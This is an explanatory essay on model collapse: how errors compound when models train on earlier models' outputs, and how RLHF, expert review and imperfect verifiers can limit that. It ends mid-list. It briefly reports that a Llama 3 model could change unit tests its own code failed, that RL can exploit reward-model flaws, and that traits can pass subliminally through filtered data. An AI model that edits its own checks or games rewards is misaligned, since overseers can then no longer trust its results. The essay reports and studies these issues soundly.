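# Whether Human Feedback and Expert Verification Can Stop Errors Compounding Across Model Generations

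## How errors pass from one model generation to the next

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People used to write nearly all of that text, but developers now add machine-written material on purpose. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) lists synthetic question-answer pairs among the roughly 12.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's training data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic datasets for code review, code rewriting and question answering in a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens. Machine-written text also gets in by accident, because developers collect much of their data from the open web. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) point out in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that detecting generated content reliably remains an open problem.

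A model's mistakes can pass to its successor through training data, a process called error propagation. Suppose a model states the wrong date for a treaty and the statement ends up in its successor's training set. The successor may learn the wrong date and repeat it in text that trains a third model. The obvious remedy is human checking, and developers already involve people in training, most visibly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. How much any check can achieve depends on which errors build up and how.

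### The training loop

Errors can pass from one model to the next when developers train a model, generate data with it, and train a successor on that data. Each model in the sequence is one generation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, is the best-known account of this process. In its formal version, each new dataset can mix newly generated material, data carried over from the previous generation and original human data, in any proportions. Its theorems cover the most severe case, in which generated data replace everything else. Much of the later debate is about whether real developers replace their data in this way or let old data accumulate.

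Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error in this loop.

The main source of error is the finite sample, and the resulting error is called statistical approximation error. A word that occurs once in a corpus of 100 words has a (1 − 1/100)^100 chance, about 37%, of not appearing in a fresh sample of 100 words drawn at the same frequencies. If it doesn't appear, a successor that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Larger samples make this loss less likely.

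Functional expressivity error comes from limited model capacity, so more data does not fix it. For example, a single bell curve fits data with two humps badly, no matter how many data points there are. If this is the only error, it does damage only in the first generation, because the second generation's bell curve can copy the first one perfectly. When combined with the other errors, it can do further damage in later generations.

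Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training, caused by biases in the optimisation method or a poorly chosen objective. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

### What a checker can and cannot see

For anyone checking outputs, it is more useful to divide errors into three kinds. Random errors vary in direction, systematic errors go in the same direction each time, and omissions are cases missing from the outputs. Finite samples produce random errors and omissions, while limited capacity and imperfect training tend to produce systematic errors.

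A verifier is any person, program or model that judges outputs before they enter training. Even a mediocre verifier helps against random errors, because these errors do not reinforce one another and removing some of the bad outputs leaves a cleaner set. Systematic errors are harder to remove, because the same falsehood appears in many outputs, where it can look like agreement, and a verifier that makes the same error will not remove it. Missing cases are harder still to correct, because selection (keeping some outputs and discarding others) cannot restore, for example, a rare disease that no output mentions. Someone has to write the case back in, or the original data have to supply it.

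Ordinary generation settings make this loss worse by removing uncommon outputs before any verifier sees them. In their survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) note that developers who sample conservatively, for example at a low "temperature" that favours the most likely words, cut such outputs from the synthetic corpus.

Xie and Hu also describe a related effect called subliminal learning. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data with no semantic connection to owls. A second model trained on that data picked up the preference, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The trait need not be an error, and the experiments tested only one step of copying, so it is unclear what happens over many generations. Still, they suggest that inspecting items one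 at a time can miss a trait carried by the dataset as a whole.

### Two worked examples

Suppose you draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. You then draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve, fit another curve to them, and keep repeating the process.

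The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean always sits at least as close to the sample as the true mean does, so the estimate comes out slightly low. On average it is (n − 1)/n of the true value, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer recover in their analysis. With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, and after 100 generations:

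(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37

Suppose each model generation is a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to 100 samples from the previous one. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original variance is left on average. Each refit also shifts the mean, which by then has drifted from its true value by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (as a root mean square). The mean squared drift equals the 63% of the variance that was lost. The final model therefore produces numbers bunched too tightly around the wrong centre.

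The 37% figure overstates how much variance a typical run of the experiment keeps, because a few runs with high variance raise the average. The median run keeps only about 13%. The textbook correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance, removes the downward bias and keeps the average variance constant across generations. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in individual runs still goes to zero. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

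More reassuringly, they found that the number of generations before the variance collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, and the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus. Under these assumptions, common words survive for a very long time, while rare ones disappear sooner.

The second example concerns facts. Suppose each generation corrupts 2% of the facts that are still correct and repairs none. The share surviving ten generations is:

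0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

Suppose each model generation corrupts 2% of the facts that the previous one had right. After ten generations about 82% of the original facts are still correct, and after 35 fewer than half are. The 2% rate is invented, and real models will not hold it constant. If the corruption is systematic, drawing more samples does not slow it, but repairing corrupted facts does. Without repair, the share of correct facts falls towards zero, however low the corruption rate. If some process restores 20% of the corrupted facts in each generation, the share levels off where corruption and repair balance, at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%.

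### What happens in language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model output using OPT-125m, a Meta language model that is tiny by present standards. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they fed it each block of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64, and used the results to train the next generation. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 20 to 28 on real text. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

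One of their prompts was about the builders of English church towers. By the ninth generation, the model's continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether such repetition was causing the damage, the researchers penalised it, and perplexity got worse.

Across the whole dataset, more of the output consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, which is the narrowing expected from the bell-curve example. At the same time, a long tail of errors appeared that the first model would never have produced, and later generations trained on them.

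Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model retains facts. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested factual retention directly in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, using Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model with about a billion parameters. They trained it lightly over about 15 generations on 8,000 short WikiText passages, with generated text making up 25%, 50% or 100% of the data. At each generation they asked it 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The subjects covered history, geography, world religions and general facts.

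With wholly synthetic data, the model failed quickly and obviously. Its text became repetitive and then turned into gibberish, and its accuracy dropped close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 25% and 50% runs are more troubling because the model kept giving well-formed, confident answers as its accuracy declined. For example, when asked about Spanish motives in the Americas before the loop began, the model gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. In the 25% run, it was still right at generation 4, but by generation 6 it answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936. By generation 10, the probability of that wrong answer had risen to 0.982. In the 50% run, the model was already wrong at generation 4.

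The training text also affected how quickly accuracy fell. On the world-religions questions, accuracy dropped by about 0.84 percentage points per generation when the loop used general passages, but by only about 0.05 points with passages chosen for their relevance to religion.

This is one small model and 500 questions, so the exact rates should not be given much weight. The paper's appendix also contradicts itself on whether a key parameter is the real or the synthetic share of the data. In the main text, it is the synthetic share, which is the only reading that fits the results, since the run labeled 100% synthetic degraded fastest. The pattern seems plausible, and it is a problem for human checking because a rater who judges how an answer reads would have noticed little wrong with the answer about Spain.

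### What counts as collapse

Researchers usually call the damage from this loop "model collapse", but they disagree on what the term means. Shumailov and colleagues define it as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

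Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Under the strictest, collapse is any increase in error on real data compared with training on real data alone. Another requires the error to grow without limit. Others refer to vanishing variance, the disappearance of rare cases, the appearance of invented data, or a change in how much a model gains from additional data. Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One research group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another judged from the same graph that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

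*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models, since nobody can afford to train many sequences of large models and average them. The bell-curve example supports this definition, because the average variance can hold steady while the individual runs collapse. The term "knowledge collapse" also has two meanings. Keisha and colleagues use it for the loss of factual accuracy, while *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses it for a continuing narrowing of ideas.

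### How long an inherited error lasts

Xie and Hu report that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, but this looks too strong as a general rule. Turgeman and Tirer study bell curves refitted to a growing pool of real and generated data, with no labels to tell the two apart. They prove that the estimates eventually converge on the truth if each new batch contains any fixed share of real data above zero. Convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that the risk comes from unstable data sources. A model in such a network can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing,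 as long as the other model draws only on stable sources.

The most precise account of how errors fade concerns diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, consider a loop in which a share f of each training set is fresh real data and the rest comes from the current model. Write p for the true distribution and p̂ for the current model's. The training mixture is then

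q = f·p + (1 − f)·p̂

and its distance from the truth is q − p = (1 − f)(p̂ − p). Their measure of error, the chi-squared divergence, squares such differences, so mixing in fresh data multiplies the inherited error by (1 − f)². Imperfect training then adds some new error, and the cycle repeats. An error made m generations ago therefore counts for only (1 − f)^(2m) of its original size. With 10% fresh data, about 12% of an error remains after ten generations. With 50%, about a millionth does.

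In simulations with 10% fresh data, the generated points spread outwards over 20 generations, so accumulated error can widen a distribution as well as narrow it. With 90% fresh data, the distribution stayed stable.

The discount formula holds only when the error added in each generation is small and the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If every generation adds at least a fixed amount of error that shows up in its outputs, the divergence from the true distribution never settles at zero, because fresh data dilute inherited errors but don't remove new ones.

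## How human ratings and expert review enter training

One way to catch the new errors that each generation adds is to have people judge, rank or correct what models write. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is part of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text (pre-training).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates what post-training tends to change by comparing how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then ran on into Jeb Bush, John McCain and almanac-like scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other post-training, gave two tidy sentences about Bush and his terms in office. Both models named the right president. Lambert thinks preference training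 largely changes style, with a smaller gain in capabilities, so it can't be assumed to correct factual errors.

### RLHF step by step

Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, give it a prompt and sample two or more answers. A person picks the best one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. If several people rate the same answers, developers have to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains.

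*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources because political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record whether the name, the extra detail or the cautious tone decided it.

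Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts how a rater would score an answer. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B | x) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the answers, and r(x,A) is the score of answer A. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A 1-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a 3-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers often build the reward model by replacing a language model's final word-predicting layer with one that outputs a single number.

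The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons can show which answer raters prefer but not whether either is good. If both answers give the wrong date for a treaty, raters still choose one. Lambert likewise notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown.

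In the last step, developers train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- π is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible answer y to a prompt x.
- E[r(x,y)] is the average score of its answers, over a range of prompts.
- π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this step.
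- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' answer probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical. The formula uses its average over prompts.
- τ is a positive number that sets how heavily the difference counts.

Without the penalty, the model can learn to give answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model, a problem known as over-optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation, the most widely used algorithm for this step, also limits the size of each update.

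The objective has an exact solution, which makes plain what the reward can do:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/τ)

The best possible π reweights the answers the reference model already gave. Suppose it gave the right answer 1% of the time and one wrong answer 99% of the time, and the right answer scores 3 points higher. With τ = 1, the right answer's odds rise about twentyfold, which brings its probability to 17%. With τ = 0.5, its probability reaches 80%. If the reference model gave the right answer a probability of zero, no reward would help. Real language models rarely assign an answer a probability of exactly zero, but an answer can receive a score only if it turns up in sampling. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas training on one prompt can change a real model's answers to others.

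Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the labels themselves. In the form used by Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, it minimises the average of −log σ(βΔ), where

Δ = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

and y_w and y_l are the winning and losing answers. Training therefore raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against the reference model, and β controls how far the model may move.

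### What each kind of intervention adds

People can also give feedback that is more or less detailed than a ranking. The table shows the most information each intervention can give the model, based on the number of possible replies. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Intervention | Most information per item | Can it add what the model did not produce? |
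|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an output | 1 bit | No |
| Rank two outputs | 1 bit, or 3 bits with four strengths of preference | No |
| Pick the best of several | 3.3 bits for 10 outputs, 4.9 bits for 30 | No |
| Rewrite a wrong answer | Every word the person changes | Yes |
| Write a demonstration | The whole answer | Yes |
| Write a reference answer for a program to apply | The correct result, which reaches the model as pass or fail | Only indirectly |
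| Write a rubric for a program to apply | The criteria, which reach the model as a score | Only indirectly |

Accepting or rejecting each answer lets a rater reject every answer to a prompt, though it looks cruder than ranking. A rater who must choose between two wrong answers can't report that both are wrong.

Picking the best of several outputs helps only if a good one is among them and the verifier recognises it. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, that chance is 65% with 10 attempts and 96% with 30. If p is 1%, it is only 10% with 10 attempts and 26% with 30.

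Rewriting and demonstration avoid this limit because a person can write something the model would never have produced. Developers train the model on this text by raising the probability of each successive word, which also makes any mistakes in the text more likely. Good answers are also hard to write, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

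Some examples in demonstration datasets are not demonstrations in this sense. Banerjee and colleagues built their fine-tuning data from the winning answers in preference pairs. Reusing preference data this way is common and sensible, but if a model wrote both answers, the resulting "demonstration" contains no more than selection could supply.

What a model learns from a reference answer depends largely on how developers use it. Suppose a physician writes the correct diagnosis for a difficult case. Developers can train the model directly on the diagnosis as a demonstration, or they can have a program use it only to mark the model's own attempts as pass or fail. If every attempt fails under the second method, all the marks are the same, and the model can't learn the diagnosis from them.

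Rubrics extend this kind of marking to tasks without a single right answer. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert reproduces one for a prompt about a museum exhibition of obscure ancient artifacts. Its ten criteria include exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and a tone that conveys intrigue. Only one criterion mentions accuracy, and none supplies a fact to check an answer against, so an answer with an invented artifact could score very well. Lambert also gives an example of instructions for writing science rubrics. These include a reference answer and call for the critical facts an answer must state, which gives the marker something to check. But the instructions address a language model as the "expert rubric writer", so human expertise enters only if a person wrote or checked the reference answer.

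Experts can also shape a rubric without writing it. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared research reports in pairs. At least three judged each pair, and the majority verdict was used as the training signal. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) starts from finished expert writing. Its method searches for criteria that distinguish expert text from the model's current text, trains the model to meet them, and repeats until the criteria no longer distinguish the two. The paper acknowledges that the learned rubrics may be biased towards the model that helped produce them. When the criteria no longer distinguish the texts, the model's writing may have improved, or the rubric may be missing its remaining faults.

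Experts can also build whole tasks for a model to practise on. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports results for an NVIDIA model trained this way. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of tasks sorted by company department, the model's pass rate on human-resources tasks rose from 10% to 33%. It did better on 24 of the 100 tasks and worse on one. On support tasks, its pass rate rose only from 20% to 25%, which could be chance.

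### Six rounds in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) documents how these methods fit together over several rounds. Meta's models are old by now, but the account is detailed enough to follow human judgements from one round to the next. Meta repeated roughly this cycle six times:

1. Annotators talked to the models and compared pairs of answers, each pair from two different models. They marked how strongly they preferred the winner and could then improve it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix.
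2. Meta fitted a reward model to all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs that annotators had rated as close.
3. For each prompt, the latest chat model wrote typically 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these answers, along with other synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated material.
5. It then applied DPO, mainly with the newest preference labels.

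These rounds amount to generations within a single product. Fine-tuning started from the pre-trained model, so each round passed mostly data to the next. Old labels also stayed in the reward model's training data longer than in DPO's, so a mistaken label from the first round could still influence which answers the reward model selected in the sixth.

People wrote little of the fine-tuning text. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual data, while model answers chosen by the reward model made up 18.8% and translated reasoning problems made up 34.6%. A model also wrote some of the "edited" answers in the preference data, in response to an annotator's feedback.

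Selection sometimes did harm by making the problem of missing cases worse. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 score code samples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed, which put those problems back in the training data.

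Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did not improve when trained on its own code, and such training could even make it worse. Meta then ran the code and returned the errors to the model for correction, producing about a million coding dialogues. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. The check was not fully independent, because the model also wrote the unit tests and could change a test that its solution failed. Meta acknowledged that it could not guarantee the code was correct.

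### How developers use people now

Since then, machine-written answers have largely replaced human ones in fine-tuning data, according to Lambert, except on some of the hardest problems. Machine-generated preference labels have replaced human labels less fully, and leading laboratories still treat the human labels as a competitive advantage. People also write prompts and unusually difficult tasks. A new prompt can bring a neglected subject, such as a rare disease, back into the training data, but it doesn't supply the correct facts about it.

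Public information about how human ratings and expert review enter training is incomplete. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. But NVIDIA's technical reports on its Nemotron models contain enough detail to trace some human contributions from one model to another.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement before giving a score. The training data combined two sets of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and part of a collection from the public Arena website, with synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this dataset for a different model. Lambert notes, however, that preference data work best when the answers come from the current family of models, since models differ in how they write. Old labels may penalise mistakes the new model no longer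 makes and fail to cover its new ones.

People had a smaller role in the chat data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). NVIDIA took prompts from public collections of conversations, sampled several answers from Zhipu AI's GLM-5 model, and used its own reward model to choose among them. For the safety data, a program translated each example into another language and back, then discarded about 10–15% because the meaning had shifted too far. People inspected only the highest- and lowest-scoring translations, to see whether the filter was removing real failures. This check can expose a badly set filter, but it will miss errors in the many translations with middling scores.

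*GLM-5* (2026) describes using expert-written responses as anchors for style and quality during the model's reinforcement learning. Those experts may therefore have had some influence on Nemotron 3 Ultra, another company's model, through GLM-5's answers, which could also have passed on GLM-5's mistakes.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used Kimi K3 to regenerate the answers to the mathematics and science problems for Super, the larger model. NVIDIA also updated Super's chat data with answers from newer Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. It trained specialist "teacher" models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged their abilities into one student model.

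The merging method, on-policy distillation, can give human preferences another way to travel. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word. As Lambert sets it out, a common version rewards the student for each word by

log π_teacher(word) − log π_student(word)

so words the teacher considers more likely than the student does become more common. If raters' preferences shaped the teacher, they can reach the student this way without a single label.

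### What reaches the next model

RLHF usually corrects the behaviour of one model. It changes that model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and leaves the training corpus as it was. Suppose raters teach a model the right date for a treaty, and its developer then trains a successor from scratch on web text that still contains the wrong one. The successor can learn the error all over again. The correction reaches it only if the developer reuses the first model's outputs, the labels or the reward model. (Continuing to train the corrected model itself would also preserve the correction, at least at first.)

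The three routes pass on different amounts of information. Outputs can pass on the date itself, along with whatever else the model gets wrong. A reused label records a judgment of two particular answers, so it helps with the date only if the answers differed on it. A reused reward model can score answers that no person has seen, but it passes on only what it learned from the labels.

Human judgement can also enter pre-training indirectly. To filter web pages for Llama 3, Meta described the quality it wanted and used Llama 2's chat model to label which pages met the description. It then trained a smaller, faster classifier on those labels and tested it as a filter for the new corpus. People wrote the description, and human preferences had shaped Llama 2, but a model labelled the individual pages. If Llama 2 consistently mislabelled some kind of page, the classifier could learn the same error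 and apply it across the corpus before anyone had rated an answer from Llama 3.

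## The view that an imperfect verifier is enough

All of these checks can fail, but some researchers think a verifier doesn't have to be right every time. If it keeps correct outputs more often than wrong ones, the selected data can still train a better model than the one that generated it.

Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm that the result is 8,633, but finding those two factors takes much longer. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, apply this idea to training data. In their view, a flawed model's outputs contain plenty of good material, which the model can't reliably pick out but an outside verifier can. The verifier only has to rank better labels above worse ones, and they conclude that "verification is all you need". An earlier workshop version of the paper presented the result as validating popular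 approaches such as RLHF.

The premise is strongest for arithmetic and code. It is weaker for plain facts, because someone who doesn't know the date of a treaty can't spot a wrong one just by reading the answer.

### The breakdown point

Feng and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about a simple task. Points come from two overlapping clouds, one for each class. A generator labels the points, a verifier discards some of the labels, and a successor learns to tell the classes apart from the rest. Three quantities decide the outcome:

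- p is the generator's error rate, the share of its labels that are wrong.
- φ (phi) is the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label.
- ψ (psi) is the chance that it keeps a wrong one.

A perfect verifier has φ = 1 and ψ = 0. Having no verifier amounts to φ = ψ = 1, since every label gets through. Of all the labels, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and survives, while a share pψ is wrong and survives. Correct labels therefore outnumber wrong ones in the training set when

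pψ < (1 − p)φ

which rearranges to

p < p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues call p* the breakdown point. They prove that, with unlimited data, the successor reaches 100% accuracy if the generator's error rate is below p* and 0% if it is above, where accuracy means agreement with the best possible classifier. The error rate is below p* when most of the surviving labels are correct. If most are wrong, accuracy falls to zero because there are only two classes, so the model learns to give the opposite of the right answer every time.

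Suppose a verifier keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. The breakdown point is then a generator error rate of 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9), or 75%. If the generator gets 400 of 1,000 labels wrong, the verifier keeps 540 of the 600 correct labels and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so the error share falls from 40% to 120/660, or about 18%. If the generator gets 800 wrong, the verifier keeps 180 correct labels and 240 wrong ones. The error share still falls, from 80% to about 57%, but wrong labels remain the majority and the successor fails completely.

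Without a verifier, the breakdown point is a 50% error rate, so at a 40% error rate the successor would also reach 100% accuracy from the unfiltered labels. In the theorem, this verifier changes the outcome only when the generator's error rate is between 50% and 75%.

Surviving errors matter more for language models, because these models tend to reproduce the mix of answers in their training data, not just the most common answer. A model that copied the surviving labels in proportion would be wrong about 18% of the time. More rounds of verification would help, since each one multiplies the odds of an error by ψ/φ, here one third. The error share would fall from 40% to 18%, then 7%, then about 2%. But this works only if the verifier's mistakes are independent from round to round. If it keeps accepting the same wrong answers, they stay in the data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data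 Verification* (2025), a study of repeated retraining, finds that a biased verifier can eventually pull the model towards the verifier's bias.

### What the theorem leaves out

With two classes, a label can be wrong in only one way, but most questions put to a language model have many possible wrong answers. If the errors are spread across them, the correct answer can be the most common even when most answers are wrong. If the generator often produces the same wrong answer and the verifier tends to accept it, that answer can dominate instead.

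Feng and colleagues also assume that the verifier's decision on one label is independent of its decision on another. Their proof requires any two points from the same class to be about equally similar. This rules out a distinct subject on which the verifier is unusually bad, but real verifiers may well have such subjects.

Suppose a verifier keeps 90% of correct answers in each of ten equally common subjects. It keeps 5% of wrong answers in nine of them but 90% in the tenth. On average it keeps 13.5% of wrong answers, which gives a high breakdown point of 0.87. In the tenth subject, though, the breakdown point is 0.5, the same as with no verifier. A generator with a 60% error rate in every subject would be below the overall breakdown point, but most of the answers kept in the tenth subject would be wrong.

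The assumption of unlimited data also matters. The breakdown point depends only on the ratio ψ/φ, so a verifier that keeps 9% of correct labels and 3% of wrong ones has the same breakdown point as the one in the first example. It keeps only a tenth as much data, which makes no difference in the theorem but matters a good deal in practice.

More data can also make results worse. In simulations with a finite supply of data, Feng and colleagues found that one weak verifier gave the best results with about 10,000 selected examples, and that results declined beyond that. This is likely because extra data averages out random errors but reinforces the verifier's consistent ones.

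### Eigenvalues and news summaries

In the first of the more realistic tests, Feng and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 symmetric matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. An ordinary program can compute them, so the researchers could always compare the model's predictions with the right answers. They trained the model on 200,000 examples and counted a prediction as correct if its total error was within 1%.

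The model often produced a correct answer without being able to identify it. With greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token at each step, it got 20.2% of the matrices right. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

Feng and colleagues then had the model label new matrices and trained successors from scratch on the results. Without verification, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a successor worse than the generator, which is what they mean by model collapse in these experiments. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

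Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that kept every correct label and a random share of the wrong ones. The successor overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the verifier lets through roughly 54% of wrong labels. They describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate and read it as the transition their theorem predicts. But greedy decoding got about 80% of the matrices wrong, so around two-thirds of the surviving labels must still have been wrong.

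The theorem would not predict success there, although beating the generator is much easier than reaching perfect accuracy. Near misses probably helped. The generator came within 2% on 66.9% of the matrices, so more than half of its "wrong" labels were nearly right, whereas a factual error such as a wrong treaty date does not offer the same benefit.

The successor's starting point also mattered, because better data did not fully undo what the original generator had already learned. In a separate test with a 2% tolerance, a new model trained from scratch on a million examples from a 50-candidate search reached 84.0%, while the original generator fine-tuned on such data reached 74.1%.

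The second task was news summarisation. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one-eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared three ways of choosing which generated summaries to keep:

- A program kept those that shared the most words with the professional summaries.
- Llama 3, fine-tuned on the full dataset, kept those it rated most probable.
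- Llama 2 did the same with its own summaries.

The program's selections worked best. A model trained on the top 12.5% of generated summaries even outperformed one trained on the full set of professional summaries. However, the researchers used the same word-overlap score to select the summaries and to test the final model, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to do well on that score. A summary could also score highly with one wrong name in it.

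Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was, surprisingly, worse at selecting them. Selecting with Llama 3 worked about as well as choosing at random, while a model trained on Llama 2's selections beat the generator. So a model that is better at a task is not necessarily better at judging another model's attempts. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from, and that it could choose from many articles outside its own training set. Its success may be due partly to the choice of articles as well as the quality of the summaries.

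The breakdown point, calculated before training, tracked performance well in both tasks, so it is a useful diagnostic, at least where developers have reference answers to estimate φ and ψ from. Both experiments cover only one round of generation, selection and retraining, so they don't show what happens when the process repeats.

### Verifiers that give the wrong reward

Verifiers can also supply rewards directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, scores each attempt. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this kind of training through the difference between the two acceptance rates:

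J = φ − ψ

If J is positive, errors mostly slow training. If it is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and can make the model worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that the verifier's errors scale the training signal by J when they depend only on whether an answer is correct. The verifier in the earlier example, with rates of 90% and 30%, would leave 60% of the signal. However, *Rate or Fate?* reports that accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting right ones.

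Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by corrupting the rewards while training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. For a random share of the groups of attempts, they reversed every test result. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with clean rewards. With 30%, it lost about two points. These results don't establish a safe error rate, because the validation set had only 90 problems and the 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

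These errors were also unusually harmless. Plesner and colleagues redrew them each time a problem came up, so the model never faced a persistent error on any problem. When they replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted the test results, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% when the tests were run. There was only one training run per judge, and the two judges differed in more than their overall accuracy.

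*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines naturally occurring errors in test suites that accept some faulty programs. As the theory predicts for a positive J, training did not amplify these errors in any of three model families, but in two of them the errors didn't fade either. Close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks, so an acceptable average can hide a lasting problem in one area.

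### Weak answers from outside

No verifier can select an answer that the model never gives. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, deal with this by adding a second source of answers, which can be a poor one. Each round has three steps:

1. The model answers every prompt several times, and a checker keeps the correct answers.
2. Prompts without a correct answer go to an outside source, such as a person, who gets at least a share β of them right.
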